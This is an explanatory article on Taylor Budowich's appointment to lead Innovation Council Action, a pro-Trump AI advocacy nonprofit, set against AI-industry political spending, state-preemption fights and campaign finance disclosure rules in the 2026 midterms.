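# Taylor Budowich's appointment to lead Innovation Council Action, a pro-Trump AI group, in the 2026 US midterms

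## AI money in the 2026 midterms and the rules that govern it

Taylor Budowich is a Republican political operative who served as a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's White House. He had earlier run MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, and worked on the 2024 campaign, according to a syndicated news story on ArcaMax. In late March 2026 he became the public head of Innovation Council Action, a new nonprofit that said it would spend at least $100 million promoting Trump's AI agenda in the year of the midterm elections, when voters choose the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. Budowich's past drew more attention than the group's budget or its endorsement by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser. The newsletter Popular Information reported that the AI industry had hired a "January 6 operative", referring to the 2021 attack on the US Capitol by Trump's supporters.

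### The dispute over state AI laws

Most of the AI money in the midterms concerns preemption, or whether Congress should stop states from regulating AI by overriding their laws with a federal rule. California has already passed several laws on AI development, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*, and in New York, state assemblyman Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, which sets safety standards for AI. The industry and the White House want a single, light-touch federal framework. They argue that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies and help China overtake them.

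In 2025 the House passed a version of Trump's main tax and spending bill that barred states from regulating AI for ten years. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had supported such a ban, but that it met opposition from both parties and the Senate removed it. All but one of the Republican senators joined the Democrats against it. The proposal had returned by November 2025, when *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* (Weigel, 2025) found Republicans openly split over it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, objected on grounds of states' rights. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies said that Trump was listening to Big Tech and should hear from religious voters, workers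 and campaigners for child safety.

These objections differ. A strict federal law might satisfy someone who worries about chatbots and children, but Greene would still object if it took power from the states. The industry has asked for some rules, paying in late 2025 for advertisements that urged lawmakers to set national standards on children, jobs and intellectual property. The sides disagree about how demanding those standards should be and whether a state may go beyond them.

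Early in 2026 the White House also directly pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Fiefia refused and made the AI industry's political money an issue in his campaign.

### Who was already spending

Leading the Future, the largest of the industry's political networks, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in announced commitments. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. It is modeled on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that helped unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Like Fairshake, it supports friendly candidates in both parties, through two arms, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans.

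Announced commitments may include money a group has not yet received. Leading the Future held $39 million at the end of 2025, according to NBC News Clone, an unofficial site that republishes NBC News reports in edited form. In the first three months of 2026, it raised another $25 million, all from Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's two founders, and gave $13 million to affiliated groups. That left about $51 million, according to filings cited in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The network said it had raised more than $140 million in total, including money raised by its affiliates. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, planned to spend at least $10 million on issue advertising by the spring and does not have to name its donors.

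Meta was funding a separate effort, aimed mostly at state races, that was expected to spend about $65 million, according to Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push*.

Public First Action, a nonprofit that favors AI safeguards and transparency rules, is on the other side. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who helps lead it, put its cash at more than $50 million in April 2026. Its only publicly known donor is the AI company Anthropic, which gave $20 million, so at least $30 million of that balance has no publicly known source. Three super PACs are tied to it: Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans, and Public First PAC, which has given money to both. Together they reported less than $3 million on hand at the end of March. Nearly all the network's money was therefore held by the nonprofit, which can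 keep its donors private, an arrangement both camps use.

### Why Trump's allies wanted a group of their own

The White House was angry with Leading the Future, although the group wants much the same federal framework as Trump and several of its donors support him. The fullest account is an NBC News report of October 2025, which survives in an unofficial copy, NBC News Clone's *'Slap in the face'*. The donors had not consulted the White House before the launch, and they planned to help Democrats as well as Republicans when Democrats needed to gain only three seats to take the House. One of the network's two leaders, Josh Vlasto, was once press secretary to Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. An unnamed White House official told NBC that a group run by "Schumer acolytes" would not have the president's blessing and that donors "should think twice". A trade-press article, *White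 House Warns Silicon Valley Donors Over Bipartisan AI Super PAC*, contains the same quotations.

The complaint was selective, since the other leader, Zac Moffatt, runs a Republican consulting firm. It also rests on two anonymous people, and the threat seems to have harmed the donors little. On March 25, 2026, days before Innovation Council Action went public, Trump named Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. But money from Trump's own donors could elect Democrats, which was a real problem for a party trying to hold the House. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* describes Budowich's group as the expected response, a well-funded AI organization that would serve only Trump's agenda.

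Sacks, a technology investor and podcast host, publicly endorsed the group. He had become the White House "AI and crypto czar", an informal title for the official who coordinates policy in those fields, but news outlets described his position in late March 2026 differently. On March 25, Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, still called him the czar and reported that he would co-chair the new council with Michael Kratsios, another technology adviser to Trump. Fox News called him a White House AI adviser in its coverage of the group's launch, and Transformer later called him only a "Trump adviser". All three place him among Trump's technology advisers, but they do not establish whether he was still czar on the day he endorsed the group.

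### Super PACs and advocacy nonprofits

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend them for or against federal candidates. It may not give money to candidates or parties, and it must act independently of them. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling allowed corporations and unions to spend on elections and a lower court, in *SpeechNow*, lifted the limits on contributions to committees that spend independently. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports. These do not always show the original source of a contribution, because a donor can be an organization funded by others, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*.

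Innovation Council Action is a 501(c)(4), a US tax category for advocacy nonprofits. According to the IRS, the federal tax agency, such a group may do some election work as long as politics is not its primary activity. Transformer takes this to mean less than half of what the group does. A 501(c)(4) does not have to publish a general list of donors. The Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) explains that since 2020 these groups have not had to name donors on their annual IRS returns, although they must keep the names in case the agency asks. Critics call this kind of spending dark money because the public cannot see the original donors.

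A nonprofit like this must file with the FEC whenever it makes independent expenditures of more than $250 on an election in a calendar year. An independent expenditure pays for a message that openly urges a vote for or against an identifiable candidate and is made without the involvement of any campaign or party. Phrases such as "Smith for Congress" automatically count as urging a vote. Without such a phrase, according to the FEC's *Making independent expenditures*, a message counts if a reasonable person could only take it as a call to elect or defeat the candidate, whatever its writer intended.

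A nonprofit must file quarterly reports, plus a report within 48 hours once its spending on a race reaches $10,000, according to the FEC's *Reporting independent expenditures on Form 5*. In the last weeks before an election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. The nonprofit must disclose the amount, the date, the company it paid, the candidate, and whether the message supported or opposed the candidate. The advertisement must also carry a notice of who paid for it.

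Whether the nonprofit must also name its donors depends on why they gave. An older FEC regulation required naming only people who gave to further the specific expenditure being reported, so donors could avoid disclosure by giving without instructions. A federal court struck down that clause in 2018. An appeals court agreed in 2020, and the FEC removed the clause in 2022 (FEC, 2022). eCFR's *How do political committees and other persons report independent expenditures?* now shows a blank in place of the clause and a note that the underlying statute remains in force.

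In guidance issued after the first ruling, the FEC (2018) interprets the statute more broadly than the old clause did. A nonprofit that reports independent expenditures must list in its quarterly report everyone who gave it more than $200 that year to influence federal elections. It must also mark which of them gave to support independent expenditures. The rapid 24-hour and 48-hour reports need not name any donors.

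### Following a $10 million gift

Suppose that a software company gives $10 million to an invented 501(c)(4), the Progress Fund, with no instructions about its use.

The gift produces no public record. The Progress Fund records the company's name in its own books. Its annual return will show the public how much it raised and spent but not the company's name, and the return covering money received in an election year normally comes after the election.

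The fund then spends $6 million on advertisements that praise American AI and ask Congress to pass a national law. The advertisements mention no candidate, so the fund reports nothing to the FEC. If it ran a television or radio advertisement that named a candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, without calling for a vote, the advertisement would fall into a separate category called electioneering communications. Once such spending passes $10,000 in a year, the fund must report it by the end of the following day, according to the FEC's *Other filers*. Donors are less likely to appear in these reports than in reports of independent expenditures.

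The Progress Fund spends another $1 million on an advertisement that tells viewers to vote for a House candidate named Smith, which is an independent expenditure. Within two days, or one if the election is near, anyone can look up the amount, the candidate and the fund's name. The fund does not have to name the software company, because the company gave for the fund's general work. If the company had sent the money with a letter saying "for the House races in November", the fund would have to list the company, the date and the amount in its next quarterly report. For an advertisement that runs in October, that report covers the quarter ending December 31, so voters would learn the company's name after the election.

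The Progress Fund gives the last $3 million to a super PAC, which reports the contribution and, later, the advertisements it buys. A reader of the filings can trace the money from the advertisements to the super PAC and then to the Progress Fund, but no further. If the company had given the money directly to the super PAC, the company's name and the amount would be public.

Of the $10 million, $4 million went to elections, which keeps the Progress Fund's election spending below half. The public can trace that $4 million to the fund but not to the company. Large sums much more often go through super PACs. In the 2024 elections, super PACs reported $2.7 billion in independent expenditures, while nonprofits and others outside the committee system reported $86 million, about 2 percent of the total from all sources (FEC, 2025). The $86 million excludes whatever nonprofits gave to super PACs.

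All of this depends on groups filing correctly, and throughout the midterm campaign the FEC could do little to those that did not. It needs four commissioners to act and fell below that number on May 1, 2025. A year later, NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reported that the commission had since been unable to open investigations, issue fines or write rules. Groups still had to file, staff continued to work, and the Justice Department could still bring criminal cases, according to Garrett (2025), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service. Trump chose two nominees in February 2026. Greenwood's *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (2026) reported that a Senate committee sent them to the full Senate on December 1, four weeks after the election.

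## The launch of Innovation Council Action in March 2026

Innovation Council Action announced its launch through the press on Sunday, March 29, 2026. Axios (2026) first reported that the new pro-AI operation planned to spend more than $100 million in the midterms and had the "blessing" of David Sacks. According to Axios, the group differed from the industry's other groups in its focus on Trump's own priorities. Fox News published a story the same day with a statement from Taylor Budowich. The New York Times also covered the announcement, and ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026) later repeated its figure of at least $100 million. On Monday, Birnbaum's (2026) Bloomberg News story, *Group plans $100 million Midterm effort to back Trump AI agenda*, added details about the group's legal form, donors and plans for rating lawmakers.

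The group would support candidates who favored deregulation and oppose those who wanted stricter AI rules, according to Fox News. This position left little room for the strict federal law that might satisfy some critics of preemption. The group also pointed to Trump's record. He had signed an executive order meant to help quash state AI safety laws, backed faster construction of data centers and promised that the United States would beat China in AI. On its website, the group promised to "unleash American innovation and American prosperity", but Popular Information found that the site had little content and used material the White House had produced.

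The launch came after the first primaries. A committee linked to Leading the Future had already spent more than $500,000 each on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Jessica Steinmann in Texas, both Republican candidates for the House, and more than $700,000 on Chris Gober, another Texas Republican. All three won in March, ABC News reported. Public opinion was unfavorable for a campaign promoting AI. In a Quinnipiac poll published on the Monday of the Bloomberg story, more than half of Americans thought AI would likely do more harm than good.

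### What the $100 million was for

News outlets agreed on the size of the pledge but described its purpose differently. Axios and Fox News wrote of spending on the midterms. Birnbaum described a campaign to promote the administration's AI agenda "during this year's midterm elections", which could include much besides helping candidates. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda* described the plan as an advertising campaign. The headline of Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* added that the campaign would "boost MAGA candidates". ABC News, relaying the Times, gave the figure without stating a purpose.

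If the $100 million was the group's entire budget for 2026, including salaries, rent, lobbying, events, online videos and policy advertisements, keeping election work below half would leave less than $50 million for electing or defeating candidates. The group could also spend nothing on candidates and still keep its promise.

If the whole $100 million were for candidates, the nonprofit would need a total budget of more than $200 million to spend that much on elections by itself. That spending would also exceed the $86 million in independent expenditures that all such groups combined reported for 2024.

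A super PAC has no limit on political work, and Transformer reported that people expected the group to set one up. But donors could stay private only by giving through the nonprofit, and any money the nonprofit transferred to the super PAC would count toward the nonprofit's own limit on political work. A $100 million election campaign with entirely anonymous donors was therefore much harder to set up than the launch coverage suggested.

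The pledge's wording also determines how anyone could check it. Money for candidates would appear in FEC reports, most of it before the vote, while a general budget would appear only as a total in the group's annual return, well after the election. An absence of FEC reports would be strong evidence that the group had not kept a promise to spend $100 million on candidates, but almost no evidence about whether it had kept a promise to spend the same amount promoting Trump's agenda. The group never had to say publicly which promise it had made. In June, when Transformer asked about the apparent closure of a political committee with a similar name, a spokesperson replied that reporting on the group's spending and structure "remains accurate", although the reports differed.

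Bloomberg and Fox News reported the group's plan to spend, but not how much money it had. Transformer later referred to a "claimed $100m war chest", which suggests the group already had the money, but no public record from the time of the launch shows that it did. The figure was ambitious. By mid-June, according to the same article, five AI-related super PACs had together spent a little over $44 million on the midterms, less than half of what Budowich's group said it would spend alone.

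### The scorecard

The group planned to rate lawmakers on how far they had supported Trump's AI agenda and use the ratings to decide whom to help and whom to oppose. Reports differ on whether the ratings existed at the launch. Fox News, citing Axios, wrote that the group "has also developed a scorecard", while Birnbaum wrote a day later that it was still compiling the ratings. Neither story gave a lawmaker's grade or explained which votes and statements would count.

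An advocacy group's scorecard depends heavily on which votes the group selects. Innovation Council Action had an awkward choice about a 2025 vote in which all but one of the Republican senators supported removing the ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill. If the group counted that vote, nearly every Republican senator would lose points, but if it left the vote out, the scorecard would omit the Senate's decision on the policy the group most wanted. The group could avoid this problem by judging lawmakers on later votes or public statements, though it would then have more freedom to reward whomever it liked.

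The A+ ratings that MediaPost listed for three lawmakers almost certainly came from the Council for Innovation Promotion, which rates members of Congress on intellectual property, and not from Innovation Council Action. The lawmakers were Senator Chris Coons (D-Delaware), Senator Thom Tillis (R-North Carolina) and Representative Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas), whom MediaPost called Nathan. IPWatchdog's *Second C4IP Congressional Scorecard Finds Pro-Innovation Efforts Lacking Among Most DC Lawmakers* (2025) reported that the Council for Innovation Promotion gave all three an A+. The grades are therefore no evidence about whom Budowich's group favored.

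### Budowich's role and his warning

News outlets described Budowich's role differently. Fox News called him the founder. Birnbaum wrote that he led the group and was "initiating" the campaign. Popular Information wrote that the AI industry had "tapped" him to lead it, which implies that someone with money chose him. A founder might instead have started the project himself and then looked for donors. Nothing public shows which happened, but all the accounts agree that he was in charge and spoke for the group.

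He told Fox News that Trump had already set the policy and "built the framework", and that the group existed so that Trump would not have to fight alone. "The cavalry is coming to back up the policymakers who stand with the president", he said, warning that it would also "hold accountable the ones who don't".

Budowich did not say how, and he named no race, lawmaker or kind of advertisement. He probably meant, as Fox News explained, that the group would oppose candidates who pushed for stricter rules. But his word "policymakers" is broader than "candidates". It could include state legislators and governors, who were writing most of the AI laws that Trump wanted to override, and officials not up for election in 2026.

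The statement mentioned neither party, but Republicans had the most reason to think it was aimed at them. Several had broken with Trump over preemption in 2025. A Democrat loses little by disagreeing with Trump about AI and may even gain from it. But a Republican who favors state AI laws has to win a primary among voters who mostly like Trump, and could face expensive advertisements from a group that Trump's former aide runs and his AI adviser has endorsed. The launch coverage does not report that Budowich had any particular Republican in mind, so this reading is an inference from the political setting.

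He told Birnbaum that he did not plan to name the group's donors, so outsiders could not confirm descriptions of it as an arm of the AI industry. AI companies or their executives may well have funded it, since they had an obvious interest in its program and were already giving heavily to similar groups, but none had publicly acknowledged a gift at the launch. Outsiders also could not tell whether the group had found new donors or was drawing on the people who funded Leading the Future.

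### Sacks's endorsement

Sacks, a prominent adviser to Trump, said in a short written statement that the group would "play a critical role in advancing the innovation agenda" of Trump and the administration, and added, "We welcome its support at this important juncture." His public approval was valuable to a new organization seeking money from people who want to be on good terms with the White House. Five months earlier, an unnamed White House official had warned donors away from Leading the Future, and now donors could see which group a Trump adviser would prefer them to fund.

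The statement does not show that Sacks had given the group money, raised money for it or had any say in its spending. It is also somewhat unclear whom he spoke for. His "we" sounds like an official welcome from the administration, but Popular Information said within days of the launch that he had recently stepped down as AI czar. Bloomberg and Fox News quoted no statement of support from Trump or the White House press office.

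The endorsement was also not a break with Leading the Future's donors. Trump had just named one of them, Marc Andreessen, to the advisory council that Sacks was to co-chair, and Sacks could endorse one group without harming his dealings with the backers of another.

Evidence of a closer connection appeared only after the election. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, reported that a recent Utah company filing names three directors of Innovation Council Action. Mark Woolway is president of Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm that Sacks founded in 2017, and Brian Murray is a partner and its chief operating officer. Chris Applegate appears to be a political fundraiser who works with Vice President JD Vance's donors. Budowich is not listed, but this does not mean that he had left or led the group in name only, since a person can run a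 nonprofit without sitting on its board.

Two of the group's three directors held senior posts at Sacks's firm. Because directors have legal authority over a nonprofit, this is a much stronger tie than a statement of support. A spokesperson for Craft denied that the firm was a donor or involved in the group, and said that its employees may serve on nonprofit boards "in their personal capacity". The filing does not contradict the denial, but it gives no information about donors and cannot show whether Woolway and Murray consulted Sacks about the group's work. Innovation Council Action and the White House did not respond to Hashim's questions.

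The filing also doesn't reliably show who controlled the group at its launch. The only known official from that spring is Charles Gantt, the treasurer of MAGA Inc., Budowich's old super PAC. Gantt was an officer and director in late April 2026, according to Transformer, but his name is not among the three that Hashim found. The board had apparently changed by the autumn, when most of the directors came from Sacks's firm. Woolway and Murray may have joined it after Sacks made his statement.

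### The group before its launch

Innovation Council Action incorporated in Utah in 2025, Birnbaum reported, several months before the public first heard of it. Starting late that year, it raised money and opened an office in Washington, which Fox News described as "quietly building its presence". None of the launch stories explained why the group chose Utah.

A super PAC called Innovation Council PAC had also registered in October 2025, with Gantt as treasurer and the same website address as the nonprofit. It closed in the spring of 2026. The group's spokesperson denied that its spending plans had ever been tied to that committee, but the shared name, website and official strongly suggest that the two were connected.

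These dates fit the idea that Trump's allies created the group in response to Leading the Future, which started in August 2025. Budowich left the White House in September, the super PAC appeared in October, and NBC News reported the White House's anger at the rival network that same month. But Birnbaum gave only the year of the nonprofit's incorporation. If that happened before August, the nonprofit existed before Leading the Future did, and if it happened before Budowich left in September, he was still a government official when someone set up the organization he would later lead. The exact date on the Utah incorporation papers would settle both points.

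The group's name also causes some confusion because another pro-Trump organization, the AI Innovation Council, had already used nearly the same one. The lawyer James Burnham opened that council in July 2025. Burnham's group said in its launch release that it wanted "America First AI" and rules that would balance oversight and opportunity. It later hosted an event called "How America Wins the AI Race", and it describes itself as a forum that works through meetings, research and public discussion.

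Both organizations favored lighter regulation and described AI as a race America must win, but so did most of Trump's allies who worked on AI. No known document or news report connects the two groups. Birnbaum and Fox News did not mention Burnham in their accounts of the launch, and he is not among the three directors on the Utah filing. Outsiders could not rule out shared donors while Budowich's group kept its donor list private. On the available evidence, they are separate organizations with similar names, and the AI Innovation Council's events and statements should not be attributed to Budowich's group.

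## Popular Information's report and other reactions

Popular Information, a subscriber-funded newsletter founded by the journalist Judd Legum, published the harshest account of the appointment on March 31, 2026, two days after the launch. It led with Budowich's past, whereas most outlets had led with the $100 million. It also made several claims about the new group, some much better supported than others.

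Popular Information wrote that Budowich advised Trump's 2020 campaign, served as chief of staff to Donald Trump Jr. and worked with him to overturn the election result. It wrote that Budowich directed more than $200,000 through a dark-money nonprofit into advertisements for the January 6 rally. Citing the House Select Committee's investigation of the Capitol attack and Budowich's deposition, it wrote that he suggested in a text message that Trump tell the rally crowd to march on the Capitol. It also wrote that he sued the committee to keep his bank records secret, founded MAGA Inc. and a linked nonprofit, Securing American Greatness, and knew how to keep donors anonymous.

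### The claims about the group

Popular Information described the group as dedicated to electing Republicans, and said in its headline that the whole $100 million would go to "MAGA candidates". The New York Times (2026), in *New Political Group to Push Trump's A.I. Agenda in Midterms*, reported that the group promised to spend at least $100 million in 2026 on its activities. These would include a large advocacy campaign for the AI policy guidelines that the White House had published that month, which sought to block state laws. The Times expected the $100 million to also cover a super PAC, so candidates would get some of the money, but the group had not said they would get all of it.

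"Republican" was also an inference, though a fairly safe one. Neither Budowich's statement nor the reports about the scorecard ruled out helping a Democrat who supported Trump's AI agenda.

The newsletter put the existing commitments of AI companies and executives at nearly $200 million. This included more than $125 million raised by Leading the Future and $65 million that Meta had given to two super PACs, one for California and one for other states.

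Trump's allies were reportedly annoyed that this money did not exclusively serve his agenda, and Popular Information wrote that the new group and Budowich's role in it were "designed to placate those concerns". NBC News had reported the White House's annoyance in October 2025, but that annoyance doesn't show who created Innovation Council Action. Popular Information presented it as fact that AI donors paid for the group as a peace offering to Trump, but Trump's allies may instead have built it themselves so that they would not have to depend on Leading the Future.

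The newsletter's own reporting on Leading the Future slightly weakens that explanation. By mid-March the network's two arms had spent about $2.9 million supporting Republicans and $2.5 million supporting Democrats, a split of roughly 54 to 46 that the newsletter described as leaning Republican. The Democratic arm had spent another $2.3 million attacking Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, but he was running in a Democratic primary, where the attacks would mainly help other Democrats. Better evidence of a Republican lean is the network's pledge of $5 million for Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman running for governor of Florida, which was reportedly meant to strengthen relations with the White House. If Leading the Future's donors were already placating Trump this way, they had less need to pay for a second organization.

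Innovation Council Action would have to report any independent expenditures to the FEC. Popular Information therefore also overstated how much the group can legally keep private when it wrote that a nonprofit of this kind does not have to file with the agency.

### Whether the AI industry chose Budowich

Popular Information wrote in its headline that the AI industry "taps" Budowich, and in the article that he had been "handed a boatload of AI cash". Both phrases imply that AI companies or their owners funded the group. But it also wrote that "there is no information about the Innovation Council's donors", so on that basis it could not have known that the money came from the AI industry.

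Innovation Council Action probably had some money by March, since Fox News reported earlier fundraising, but no outlet reported the amount or the donors. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that Innovation Council PAC, the super PAC with the same website, had raised and spent nothing by April 30. The PAC is therefore unlikely to hold a large amount of cash, but the nonprofit's bank balance remains unknown.

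Proving the headline would first require a list of the group's early donors showing that most of the money came from AI companies, their executives or their investors. Even then, if Budowich founded the group, as Fox News reported, and then asked AI executives for money, the industry funded him but did not choose him. Proving that it chose him would take evidence such as board minutes, a contract, messages among the donors or a participant's account. The group's annual return should eventually list its directors and officers and their pay, which would help show who had formal authority over Budowich.

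Some circumstantial evidence supports the newsletter's version. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. in September 2025, according to Popular Information. At least one leading AI executive was therefore willing to fund an openly pro-Trump organization that Budowich had previously run. Birnbaum also connected the new group to the industry, writing that it "adds new heft" to the industry's election efforts. But she was describing whom the group would help, which doesn't show that the industry funds it.

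Evidence from later in the year points more toward Sacks and Trump's political circle. Most of the directors in the Utah filing came from Sacks's investment firm. In the autumn, AI companies called on the government to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Sacks warned that this would lead to "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, and Innovation Council Action repeated his argument, Hashim reported.

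That dispute came months after the launch, so it does not show who funded the group in March. It does show that the phrase "the AI industry" is too broad, since it covers investors, chipmakers and the companies that build AI models. By autumn the group was publicly opposing something that some of those companies wanted. The facts available in March supported a narrower headline saying that a former Trump aide was leading a pro-AI group with secret donors.

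### The deleted "hoaxes" pages

The newsletter Popular Information found that the group had created, and later taken offline, a series of pages on its website that called concerns about AI job losses, data center energy use, and AI safety "hoaxes." Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had indexed the pages.

Search engines build their indexes by visiting public web addresses and recording what they find, and an entry can remain after the page is gone. An entry for a page on the group's site is therefore good evidence that the page once existed and was public. It does not show who wrote the text or whether Budowich had approved it. It also does not show whether the group had finished the pages and then changed its mind, or had left drafts on a live website by mistake.

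Popular Information quoted only the word "hoaxes" and did not say when the pages went up or came down. It included no reply from the group, and no archived copy or later explanation is publicly known. Transformer examined the group's activities in June and its directors in November without mentioning the pages. Without a fuller text, it is unclear whether a page about a jobs "hoax" disputed one forecast with figures, which would be an ordinary, if rude, policy argument, or dismissed the entire subject.

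"Hoax" is a stronger accusation than "mistake" because it implies that someone is deceiving the public on purpose. It is an odd charge for a pro-AI group to make about safety, because some of the gravest warnings come from people inside the industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report on the industry's political spending, points this out.

Trump later used similar language. In September he dismissed popular concerns about unrestrained AI development as a hoax and a pro-Chinese talking point, according to International Business Times' *Trump Announces New 'AI Force', Maintains Pro-AI Stance* (2026). He has called many things hoaxes, so the similarity does not show that the White House wrote the group's pages or that the group gave him the idea. But it does make it less likely that the pages were deleted because they were too extreme for Trump,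 whose agenda the group existed to promote.

### How other outlets introduced him

Birnbaum introduced Budowich as "a former top aide" to Trump, then listed his White House post, his leadership of MAGA Inc. and his work on the 2024 campaign. The New York Times called him a "longtime Trump political adviser" who had been deputy chief of staff, and described his group as "explicitly aligned with the Trump operation". Fox News mentioned "Trump allies" in its headline but identified Budowich only as the group's founder, without mentioning his White House job.

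MediaPost called Budowich a former deputy chief of staff and an AI adviser to Trump. No other account of the launch supports the second description, and the writer may have confused him with Sacks, whom Birnbaum called an AI adviser in a story that MediaPost drew on.

Birnbaum's introduction is the most useful for judging whether Budowich could do the job, because MAGA Inc. was also a very large political spending operation. "Former deputy chief of staff" shows his access to Trump but not his experience with outside money. "Longtime adviser" is vague enough to cover the 2020 campaign and its aftermath without mentioning either.

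Neither Birnbaum nor Fox News mentioned January 6, an omission that matters because a congressional committee had questioned Budowich about it. Popular Information's label, by contrast, reduces his career to one episode. Donors looking for someone to run a $100 million campaign had more obvious reasons to want him.

### Reactions to Budowich himself

Few people commented publicly on Budowich by name. Sacks praised the group in his endorsement but did not mention Budowich. There is no known public statement about the appointment from Trump, the White House press office, any member of Congress, Leading the Future or Public First Action. Popular Information quoted Stephen Miller, a senior Trump adviser, calling Budowich "one of the true MAGA faithful", but did not present the remark as a response to the appointment.

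Watchdog groups also paid him little attention. In July the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, published *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026). It lists seven "AI villains": Sacks, Marc Andreessen, Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Larry Ellison, Michael Kratsios and OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane. The list does not include Budowich or his group.

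Budowich may be missing from the list because his group had no visible election spending to criticize, while Leading the Future had spent more than $8 million to help defeat Bores. The list concentrates on people who shape the administration's AI policy, but that is a less likely reason for his absence because its scope included political spending. The entry on Lehane also covers his advice on the creation of Leading the Future.

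Criticism of the group in the autumn focused more on Sacks. In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* described Innovation Council Action as a dark-money group linked to him and as part of the AI industry. Again, there was no public list of donors to confirm the industry connection. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, an advocacy group that scrutinizes AI companies.

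Budowich's history may also have mattered less to some of his natural opponents on the right. In May more than 60 Trump allies sent the president a letter asking him to require testing and approval of the most powerful AI models before release. The letter challenged the hands-off policy that Budowich's group promoted, not his appointment. The signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the activist Amy Kremer, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Kremer had led Women for America First, the organization behind the January 6 rally near the White House. She and Budowich had both worked to bring people to that rally, but five years later they disagreed over AI policy.

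### Reactions to AI money in general

The wider campaign by AI donors drew far more criticism than Budowich's appointment, and most of it would have arisen without him. When Leading the Future pledged at least $100 million for the midterms, Common Dreams' *‘What Oligarchy Looks Like’* attacked the plan as an attempt by Silicon Valley elites to get a friendlier Congress. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, estimated that technology firms spent hundreds of millions of dollars on Trump and his party over 2024 and 2025, and Straight Arrow News' *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* repeated the figure. Public Citizen is not known to have commented on Budowich.

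Campaign Legal Center, which seeks tighter rules on political money, made the most detailed complaints. In its September report, it calculated that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to super PACs and dark-money groups before the midterms. It compared these donors to the cryptocurrency industry, which had used election spending to resist regulation. The total includes donors who disagree with each other. Anthropic's money, for example, supported a group that wants AI safeguards. The center objected to a handful of rich donors having so much influence, whichever policy they prefer.

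In May the center had also filed an FEC complaint against American Mission and Think Big, Leading the Future's arms for Republicans and Democrats. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) describes the allegation that each committee had sent more than 90 percent of its spending, over $10 million in total, to two Delaware corporations that were registered on the same day and used mail centers as their official addresses. The center argued that this improperly hid which companies had made the advertisements and sent the messages. The FEC had too few commissioners to open an investigation.

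The same month, the Tech Oversight Project (2026), an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, condemned Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network. The group was responding to a WIRED report that the nonprofit had used vendors to recruit left-leaning influencers on TikTok and Instagram without disclosing who funded the advertisements. Neither this criticism nor the FEC complaint concerned Innovation Council Action.

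Politicians argued mostly about policy. Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat* reported that Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, agreed with Bannon that the federal government needed to regulate AI. Republican leaders in Congress still wanted to preempt state AI laws. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that state laws were "hurting innovation", in a July report that the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu republished.

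In the same report, Brad Carson of Public First Action, which has fought attempts to override state AI laws, accepted that preemption could be right if Congress passed comprehensive federal legislation. He therefore disagreed with the White House partly over what a federal law would contain.

Carson also made a promise that closely resembled Budowich's offer of a "cavalry" for lawmakers who stood with Trump. Announcing in June that Public First Action had raised $80 million, Carson said that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards", according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had given only its first $20 million, so three-quarters of the total came from elsewhere.

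Some of that money went to Republicans. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Public First Action was starting a $15 million project to support Republican candidates, with more than $7 million in advertising for conservatives who backed AI regulation. Its co-founder Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, accused AI executives of telling Washington that "any guardrail is an attack on innovation". The advertising supported Senators Josh Hawley of Missouri, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Ashley Moody of Florida, as well as Byron Donalds, for whom Leading the Future had pledged $5 million.

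By late October, the AI super PACs were changing tactics in response to criticism from both parties, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

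## The advertising for the January 6 rally

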